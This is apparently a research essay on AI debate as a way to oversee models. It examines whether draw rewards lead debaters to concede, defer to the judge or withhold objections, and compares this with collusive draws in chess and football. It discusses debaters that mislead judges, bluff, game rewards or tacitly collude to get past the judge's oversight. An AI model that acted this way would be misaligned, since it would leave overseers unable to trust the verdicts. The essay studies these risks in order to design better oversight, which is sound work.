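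Next they described a judge whose character clashed with the model's own answer and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. All four models abandoned their earlier answers much more often than when the prompt didn't describe the judge. This may be strategy rather than deference, since the prompt had told the models to convince that judge. In the kidney debate, Alice and Bob might likewise both choose the judge's favourite patient without being trained to.

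In the debates, each side had three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had to pick a winner. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim behind AI debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation is that the debaters and the judge may share many moral views, so the side a debater believes is often the side the judge already favours. The judge chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare debaters on questions where the judge is known to disagree with them.

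That 85% also suggests that attacks seldom change this judge's mind, though this is partly because some questions have an obvious answer, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. Dropping the questions on which a model wavered probably also removed many questions with no obvious answer.

GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that a single model had written for opposite sides of a question, without knowing which side the model believed. It rated the arguments for the side the model didn't believe as clearer and more relevant, and found that they attacked the opponent more. A debater that doesn't believe its own side can evidently still attack vigorously when the rules forbid conceding.

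Allowing draws may give a debater a motive to concede. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of a model that favours the younger patient, and the designer assigns Bob to argue for the older one. If Bob wins only 30% of such debates, a draw worth 1/2 is much better for him. Alice has no reason to agree to a draw unless she is also deferential.

### What a reward for winning did to concessions

The DeepMind experiment on mathematics did train its debaters with a reward. Bob usually lost the judge's votes when he conceded, and his early concessions became rare by the end of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, he ended up behaving the same way under two nearly opposite prompts. One called him an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and the other told him never to suggest that a solution was correct, even if he couldn't find a mistake.

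This is the best evidence so far that a reward can change how often debaters concede. Bob started with the same prompt and habits from earlier training, and then the reward trained the concessions away. The researchers describe concessions only as frequent or rare, without giving a count. They also never tested a known reward for conceding. They briefly mention preliminary runs that permitted draws, but don't report the payoff for a draw or the number of draws.

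Only some of Bob's later objections were valid. In one debate, about 65% of the way through training, Alice minimised an expression by using a boundary value that the variables could never reach. Bob pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge ruled against her. In another, about 60% of the way through, Alice correctly found two solutions to a problem about logarithms, and Bob claimed that she had contradicted herself over a special case. The judge checked her working and rejected his objection.

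The researchers also tested whether the reward could overcome an instruction to mislead, by telling Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. At first she complied, sometimes so clumsily that she mentioned the instruction in her answer. As training went on, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and her best accuracy was similar to that of an Alice with the normal prompt.

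These reversals make the prompted studies weak evidence about how trained debaters would behave. Brief training might remove GPT-4.1's deference, or strengthen it if the reward for a draw were high enough.

A separate test rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, so he had to support Alice whenever she was right. This came closer to rewarding honest concessions. Bob could learn when to concede, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

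This may be partly because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still end in the right number. So even after Bob exposed a flaw, the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself. In the kidney debate there is no correct verdict to check, so a designer couldn't use this reward.

The DeepMind researchers list value judgements among the tasks where debate is most needed, because these have no answer key. But they tested debate only on mathematics, and they say the most critical open question is whether its benefits carry over to subjects without checkable answers. A critic that never concedes could do more damage in those subjects, because the judge can't expose a bluff by checking the calculations.

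### Trained debaters that hardly learned

Rewards have no effect if the debaters can't learn from them. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models on a form of debate designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a long argument. It works as follows:

1. A model called the prover claims that a certain answer is correct and splits the claim into smaller ones.
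2. A second model, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of them to split further, ideally the one on which the estimator is most mistaken.
4. They repeat this until a claim is simple enough for an outside model to check.

In theory, an honest prover earns a positive reward on average, and a dishonest one earns a negative reward if the estimator's probabilities are accurate. The questions were about long reading passages and had known answers. Guan and Hou trained the prover with GRPO. They trained the estimator on the known answers, rather than on beating the prover, to reduce its squared error, (p − y)², where p is its stated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

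Neither model improved reliably. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its outputs stayed close to those of the untrained model. Its smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, although it had access to the passage. Someone who saw only those probabilities might conclude that the question was too close to call.

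Probabilities stuck at 0.5 could also have made it harder for the prover to learn. The estimator's squared error is then 0.25 whether a claim is true or false, so the prover gains nothing by choosing one claim over another. Similarly, when every debate ends in a draw, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. But the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned to exploit anything, and the results are better described as a failure to learn. Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between the incentives and the training method, but the study's limitations suggest a more ordinary explanation. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, the outside model's checks were noisy, and the prover received an update only once every five rounds of training.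 DeepMind's larger model responded strongly to its reward, so I wouldn't read this as evidence that debaters in general can't respond to theirs.

### Which causes the studies can separate

| Study | Reward | Could debaters concede? | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | None, prompts only | Yes | The effect of speaking order from the quality of an argument |
| Carro and colleagues | None, prompts only | No | A model's own view from the side it picks to please a judge |
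| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | For winning votes | Yes, usually at a loss | The effect of reward from that of prompts and earlier habits |
| Guan and Hou | For the prover; the estimator learned from an answer key | No | None of the causes, because little learning took place |

None of these studies varied the payoff for a draw, so they can't show that this payoff causes concessions. They also didn't change Alice's reasons while keeping her verdict the same, so they can't separate persuasion from deference.

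### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train the same starting model at several draw values, for example 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 0.6, with three random seeds for each, making twelve runs. Every run would use the same judge, length penalty and training method, and an even mixture of open moral questions and questions with checkable answers. The designer would assign sides and then swap them, so that the debaters couldn't both choose the side the judge favours.

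The predictions in the table come from the earlier formula for the gain from attacking a conceding opponent. The attack cost is set to 0.06, the risk of backfiring to zero, and the chance of success to 0.1 on moral questions and 0.5 on checkable ones. These values are guesses that the experimenter should replace with measurements.

| Draw value d | Gain from attacking, moral question | Gain from attacking, checkable question |
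|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.04 | +0.44 |
| 1/3 | +0.007 | +0.27 |
| 1/2 | −0.01 | +0.19 |
| 0.6 | −0.02 | +0.14 |

Concessions on moral questions should therefore become more common somewhere between d = 1/3 and d = 1/2, while debaters should keep attacking on checkable questions at all four values. If the concession rate is the same at every draw value, the reward probably isn't the cause. That conclusion requires evidence that training worked, which the checkable questions can provide. If debaters don't get better at exposing errors on those questions, the experiment has failed in the same way as Guan and Hou's, and the moral results are uninformative.

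To count concessions, people who don't know the draw value would read a sample of the debates and mark whether each debater tried to refute the other. A separate model could label the rest once its labels matched theirs. Garbled replies need their own category, because a careless count could treat them as concessions. Guan and Hou's untrained baseline had a similar problem, in that some apparently perfect scores came from cases where the estimator hadn't given a valid probability.

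The number of training runs matters more than the number of debates, because debates from the same run share whatever habits that run produced. About 290 debates at each of two draw values would normally be enough to distinguish a concession rate of 20% from one of 30%, but even thousands of debates from one run can't replace a second run.

Withheld objections are harder to measure. The experimenter could tell a saved copy of Bob that the debate is over, then ask it for its best objection. Suppose the copy gives a serious objection in 120 of 200 debates, and Bob never raised that objection in 90 of those 120. The rate of withheld objections is then 75%. If the rate is 30% in the runs at d = 1/3, the higher draw value is probably making Bob withhold objections.

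As a second check, an experimenter could search the debaters' private reasoning for objections they never raised in the debate. DeepMind's debaters thought through each turn in a section hidden from both the judge and the opponent. On checkable questions, the experimenter could also plant errors as a third measure.

To separate deference from persuasion, the experimenter would show Bob three versions of Alice's turn: her full argument, a deliberately weak argument, or only her verdict. If he concedes 45% of the time to the full argument and 40% to the bare verdict, he is mostly deferring. If the second figure is 5% instead, he is conceding mostly because of her reasons. Running this test before training, and again afterwards at each draw value, would show whether the reward had changed either tendency.

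If concessions on moral questions rise with d while the saved copies of Bob have no serious objections left to offer, that would count in favour of a generous draw value. The debaters would be giving up only bad attacks, and the draws would be honest.

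## Observation of human contests: draws in chess and football

For decades, chess and football organisers have rewarded skilled competitors for draws under several rules, changed the rules, and recorded the results. This is roughly what the missing experiment would do with AI debaters. The competitors had strong reasons to respond to the rules, because their titles and careers depended on the points.

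| Rule | Total paid, decided game | Total paid, draw | Draw value d, if a win is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Football, old rule: 2 for a win, 1 for a draw | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Football, current rule: 3 for a win, 1 for a draw | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Armageddon chess: Black wins if the game is drawn | 1 | 1 | 0 for White, 1 for Black |

An ordinary chess game is constant-sum, so the players can't both gain points by agreeing to a draw. They often agree to one anyway, sometimes before they have really started to play.

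### Why chess players agree to draws

A chess player may offer a draw at any point, and the game ends if the opponent accepts. A "grandmaster draw" is one agreed in fewer than about twenty moves without either side seriously trying to win. In the 1967 Soviet championship, Lev Polugaevsky and Mikhail Tal shared the lead with two rounds left when they played each other. Polugaevsky offered a draw after two moves. Tal accepted, but they played about a dozen more moves "for decency's sake". Two debaters who had agreed to draw might similarly exchange token refutations.

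One reason players agree to such draws is to avoid tiring themselves. Suppose a hard game today lowers each player's expected score tomorrow by 0.05. Two evenly matched players average half a point today whether they fight or agree to a quick draw, but if they fight, each loses 0.05 points on average to the next day's opponent. The tournament still awards one point per game, but fighting has an attack cost for these two players, so both do better by drawing.

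Players also agree to draws because they are afraid of losing. In 1958 the teenage Bobby Fischer drew with Yuri Averbakh in an unclear position in which Averbakh was a piece ahead. Fischer explained that he had been afraid of losing to a Russian grandmaster and that Averbakh had been afraid of losing to a kid.

However, many draws have nothing to do with caution. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate at up to 65–75% among elite players and 95% among the best chess programs. Fatigue and fear of embarrassment can't explain the programs' draws, which happen because neither side makes a mistake that the other can exploit. A high draw rate alone therefore isn't evidence that the players have stopped trying.

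Evenly matched players also draw more often. In his newspaper column *Chess*, the grandmaster Jon Speelman (1999) counted draws in 49% of 2,062 games from selected strong tournaments. In a database of 1.1 million games, which included many mismatches, 34% were draws. Since self-play keeps debaters evenly matched, a fair number of debates should end in draws even when the debaters attack each other hard.

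### Did Soviet players collude?

Tournaments give players another reason to draw, because two of them can gain at the expense of a third. During the Cold War, the winner of chess's Candidates Tournament earned a match against the world champion. The tournament was a round-robin, in which every player met every other, and the Soviet Union usually had several entrants. If the Soviet players drew quickly with each other, they could save their energy for their games against everyone else.

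At a 1952 qualifying chess tournament in Saltsjöbaden, Sweden, five Soviet players took the top five places and drew all ten games between them. *Calculating Collusion* (2010), part of a blog series on the world championship, notes that only one of the ten lasted longer than 22 moves. Alexander Kotov, who won the tournament, attacked most of his foreign opponents but drew with the other Soviet players in 15 to 20 moves.

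In *Did the Soviets collude?*, economists Moul and Nye (2009) tested for a drawing pact among Soviet chess players using games from 1940 to 1978. They compared international qualifying tournaments with Soviet national championships, where there were no foreigners to save energy for. If Soviet players drew with each other abroad only because they were cautious or evenly matched, they should have drawn about as often at home, after allowing for their strength.

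Moul and Nye found that the results were inconsistent with real competition between the Soviet players and consistent with a drawing pact. They also simulated the five Candidates Tournaments from 1950 to 1962, all of which Soviet players won. In the simulations, Soviet players had a 60% chance of winning all five with collusion and a 25% chance without it. If the chance of a Soviet win was the same in each tournament, collusion raised that chance from about 76% to about 90%.

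The sweep is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than the pattern of draws, since it was only 2.4 times as likely with collusion as without. The simulated benefit of collusion changed between versions of the study. WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006), a university news article about an earlier draft, put the chance of a sweep with collusion at more than three in four.

*Calculating Collusion* criticises the ratings the draft used to measure the players' strength. Soviet and Western players rarely met, so their ratings may not have been on the same scale. The ratings made the American Samuel Reshevsky the favourite for the 1953 tournament, although Vasily Smyslov had beaten him four times and drawn nine times in their post-war games without losing. They also put Gideon Ståhlberg of Sweden, who finished last, level with three leading Soviet players.

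This objection seriously weakens the draft's estimate that collusion cut Reshevsky's chance of winning in 1953 from 27% to 8%. It weakens the comparison of draw rates less, because a rating error that affects all Soviet players equally doesn't change how evenly matched they are with each other.

The blog post also points out that the draft excluded games involving unrated players, most of them from Soviet championships. It argues that strong players probably won most of those games, so the remaining games contained too many draws. But if this is right, the exclusion would raise the draw rate at home and make the excess abroad look smaller, so it probably made collusion harder to detect.

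A stronger objection is that Soviet officials may have been stricter at home. In the national championship of late 1952, players could not agree to a draw before move 30 without an official's consent. Averbakh also recalled judges complaining about an 11-move draw by Tigran Petrosian in a later championship. That supervision could explain some of the difference between home and abroad.

### The drawing pact at Curaçao

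The best-known accusation concerns the 1962 Candidates Tournament in Curaçao. Petrosian, Paul Keres and Efim Geller drew all twelve of their games with each other, in an average of 19 moves. Petrosian won with 17½ points, Keres and Geller had 17, and Fischer came fourth with 14. In *Sports Illustrated*, Fischer then accused the Soviet players of agreeing the draws in advance.

Hankin (2020), in *A generalization of the Bradley–Terry model for draws in chess*, tested this using only the results of the tournament. His model treats a game as a contest between three competitors: the two players and an imaginary one who wins if the game is drawn. If the players' strengths are a and b, White's advantage is w and the imaginary competitor's strength is D, then

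chance of a draw = D / (a + b + w + D).

The test allows a larger D in games between the suspected colluders. For example, with a = b = 1 and no advantage for White, D = 2 gives a 50% chance of a draw and D = 18 gives a 90% chance. Hankin found evidence of collusion. The probability of seeing such a pattern by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

This shows that the draws weren't just luck, but not that the players had agreed on them. Friends who disliked playing hard against each other could produce the same results. Hankin also reports evidence that the pact was effective, though he writes in his abstract that "noncollusive games are less detrimental to future play than collusive games". If quick draws saved energy, one would expect the opposite, so the wording may be a slip.

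Testimony helps a little in judging whether the draws were arranged. *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*, a post on the chess site Lichess, collects statements from people who were there. Viktor Korchnoi, a Soviet player who wasn't part of the group, wrote that Petrosian arranged the draws with Geller and that they persuaded Keres to join. He thought skipping eight hard games each gave them a great advantage in the tropical heat. But Fischer's own assistant, Arthur Bisguier, wouldn't call it a pact because he didn't know whether they had agreed to anything. Petrosian and Geller were also friends who had often drawn with each other before.

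The draws gave the three players rest and protected them from losing. Fischer complained that they gave each other half a point every time they drew, but their twelve games would have given them 12 points in total whatever the results. Eliot Hearst wrote in *Chess Life* in 1962 that the strategy made sense only because Fischer started badly. If he had won his first few games, the draws would have left them further behind him.

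Fischer also accused Korchnoi of losing to the other three on purpose. Korchnoi denied it, and few people believe the accusation. Losing on purpose would have been a much greater sacrifice for him than agreeing to a draw, since he would have given up his own chance of winning.

FIDE, the international chess federation, responded by replacing the round-robin with knockout matches from the next cycle until 2013. Two players in a knockout match can't both advance, so neither has a reason to help the other. The new format removed the incentive to collude without changing the payoff for a draw. Players still drew games, and all 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match were draws.

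### Rules against early draws

FIDE's first rulebook, from 1929, required players to make thirty moves before agreeing to a draw. FIDE dropped the rule in 1952, then restored a version of it in 1962, with a loss for both players as the penalty. Players ignored it or got around it by repeating a position three times, which produces a draw without an agreement. FIDE tightened the rule in 1963 and abandoned it in 1964 because it hadn't encouraged players to attack.

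An organiser who can withhold money may do better. Luis Rentero, who ran the tournament in Linares, Spain, put a clause in many players' contracts that cost them their appearance money if they agreed to a draw before move 40. Speelman found that 46% of Linares games in the 1990s were drawn, compared with 49% in his whole sample. Seven of the eight other tournaments in his list since 1963 had a higher draw rate.

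Speelman warned that he had too little data for a statistical conclusion. Rentero also hated draws, so he may have invited players who liked to attack. Another grandmaster, John Nunn, later suggested that organisers could solve the problem by not inviting players known for short draws.

Draw rates can also change when the rules don't. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) found that draws in classical chess became 4.27 percentage points more common after Covid, with fewer wins for both White and Black. The increase didn't continue an earlier trend, and it lasted until the end of the data. This increase is larger than the gap between Linares and the rest of Speelman's sample, so simply comparing draw rates before and after a new rule could easily mislead.

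The Sofia rules, named after a 2005 tournament in the Bulgarian capital, go further by banning draws by agreement. Players can still draw by repeating moves or reaching a position in which neither side can force a win. In some versions, an official, advised by a grandmaster, decides whether a position is a theoretical draw. These rules are the closest chess has come to a refutation requirement, but two players who want a draw can still steer towards a harmless repetition.

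The grandmaster Larry Kaufman and the correspondence player Arno Nickel suggested splitting the point unevenly in some draws. A player who delivers stalemate (leaving the opponent with no legal move but not in check) would get ¾ of a point and the opponent ¼. A player who brings about a threefold repetition would get only ¼. The two scores still add up to 1, so this graded score gives the players no joint reason to collude. In computer games meant to imitate world championship play, rules like these cut the draw rate from 65.6% to 22.6%. Some of that fall is presumably relabelling, since a stalemate no longer counts as a draw.

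Some chess tournaments, including one in Bilbao in 2008, have used football's rule of three points for a win. Kaufman objected that chess has many draws because White's advantage isn't big enough to force a win, so the rule would only reward unsound moves. Critics also pointed out that two players who meet twice could agree to win one game each, which would give them 3 points each instead of the 2 from two draws.

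Armageddon games avoid that problem because a draw counts as a win for Black, so one player always gets the full point. White has to win but usually gets more time on the clock. Some organisers let the players bid, and whoever accepts less time gets Black. Debaters could likewise bid for draw odds by accepting a shorter word limit, so the designer wouldn't have to guess what the odds are worth. Bidding wouldn't settle which patient should get the kidney by default.

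Tournaments generally use Armageddon to break ties after longer games. Two players can therefore agree to a quick draw in the longer game and decide the winner in a fast one. Like a coin flip after a drawn debate, this tiebreak gives evenly matched players little added reason to try to win the longer game.

### Three points for a win in football

In 1994 FIFA, which governs world football, switched from two points for a win to three, to discourage teams from settling for a draw. Many national leagues had already made the same change.

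Awarding 3 points for a win instead of 2 affects a football team differently depending on the score. When a match is level near the end, a winning goal now earns a team 2 extra points instead of 1, while conceding still loses it 1, so it has more reason to attack. But a team leading by one goal now loses 2 points instead of 1 if its opponent equalises, so it has more reason to defend.

Research on the overall effect is mixed. *Tournament design* (2024), a review of research on sporting competitions, reports that Moschini (2010) found significantly more goals and fewer draws under the new rule. *Encouraging offensive play* (2025) cites another study that found the rule worked as intended in Italy. It also cites Hon and Parinduri, who looked for a sudden change in German matches when the rule took effect and found no evidence of more goals or fewer draws. Other researchers think the German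 draw rate fluctuates too much from year to year to reveal an effect.

Theoretical predictions of the rule's effect are also mixed. *Encouraging offensive play* describes one model in which the rule can make matches more defensive if home advantage is strong enough, and another in which its effect on draws depends on how unequal the teams are. Another study found that teams still cared more about avoiding defeat than about winning.

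In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied how teams played as well as their results. They compared each team's behaviour in its league, where the reward for a win had changed, with its behaviour in a competition where the reward had not. If a team had just adopted a new style, the change should have appeared in both competitions.

They found that teams attacked more but also put much more effort into sabotage, such as fouling to stop the opponent from playing well. The two effects cancelled out, so the number of goals didn't change. Teams also became more conservative once they were ahead.

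These results are hard to reconcile with Moschini's finding of more goals. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's comparison is more convincing than a simple before-and-after one, but their results may not hold in every league. Even so, their study gives some real-world support to the worry that a draw penalty would encourage unfair attacks as well as fair ones.

### The 1982 match between West Germany and Austria

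Penalising draws does not prevent collusion when one side's win suits both. At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany and Austria played the last match in a group of four from which two teams would advance. Austria and Algeria had four points each, and West Germany had two. Goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) would separate teams level on points, and was +3 for Austria, +2 for West Germany and 0 for Algeria.

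Algeria and Chile, the fourth team, had finished their matches the day before, so West Germany and Austria knew what they needed. A draw would eliminate West Germany. A West German win by one or two goals would leave three teams on four points and put West Germany and Austria through. A 3–0 West German win would eliminate Austria.

West Germany scored after about ten minutes, and the two teams hardly attacked for the rest of the match. It finished 1–0, which eliminated Algeria.

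The players didn't need an agreement. Once West Germany led, another goal would not improve its chance of advancing, while an equaliser would eliminate it. Austria was also going through at that score, and exposing its defence to attack would only endanger its place. Each side therefore did best by playing passively as long as the other did too.

Three points for a win wouldn't have changed any of this. All three teams would have had six points after a 1–0 West German win, and West Germany would still have gone out after a draw. The important payoff was a place in the next round, which exactly two of the four teams would get. The group as a whole was therefore constant-sum, but West Germany and Austria could both advance at Algeria's expense.

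FIFA now starts the final matches in a group at the same time, which makes it harder for teams to know which result will suit them both, but some opportunities for collusion remain. *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion* (Csató, 2022) studies tournaments that rank teams level on points by the results of the matches between them. In simulations based on the 2024 European Championship, this rule alone raised the probability of a situation vulnerable to collusion by 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points, and changing the order of the matches hardly helped. These figures are for opportunities to collude, not actual collusion.

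Organisers can look for such situations in advance. *Evaluating Competitiveness in UEFA's New Champions League Format* (2025) describes a method that assumes a match ends in a draw and works out the worst final position each team could finish in. If a draw guarantees both teams what they need, the match is open to collusion. The researchers also check for narrow defeats that suit both teams, and say these can occur only in the losing team's last match.

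### Applying this evidence to AI debate

A debate designer could run a similar check by listing every verdict and asking whether any leaves both debaters better off than an honest contest would. The check has to include the rewards' later consequences. An ordinary training debate between two copies of a model has no other competitors, so it lacks the incentive behind the Soviet draws and the 1982 match. That incentive could return if developers ranked many debaters and kept only the best.

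The motive of saving effort applies less well to AI debate. An AI debater doesn't arrive tired at its next debate, so the most common excuse for a grandmaster draw doesn't apply unless the trainer creates an equivalent, such as a length penalty. The designer can remove that penalty or compensate for it, but a chess organiser can't give players back the energy they spend on a game.

The evidence from football probably understates how much a draw penalty could encourage unfair attacks in debate. A football player can stop an attack with a foul, but can't use one to persuade the referee that the ball went into the net. Checkmate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion either. A debate judge has to decide whether an attack succeeded, so a debater can win with an unfair one.

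Outsiders can also check a chess draw afterwards. Fischer said that Petrosian had a winning position when he agreed to a 14-move draw with Keres at Curaçao. The Lichess post supports this with an evaluation from the chess program Stockfish, which puts Petrosian ahead by the equivalent of almost two pawns. No such program exists for the kidney debate, so the hospital cannot check in this way whether Alice was winning when she conceded.

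The Soviet players also had separate ambitions, and only one of them could win. Korchnoi later said that Petrosian and Geller ended up colluding against Keres. In the second-to-last round, Keres had an unfinished game against the American Pal Benko, who wrote that Petrosian and Geller offered to help him analyse it. Benko refused but won anyway, and Keres finished half a point behind Petrosian. Copies of one model are also rewarded separately, but they are likely to reason alike and may share preferences, so a pact between them could be harder to break.
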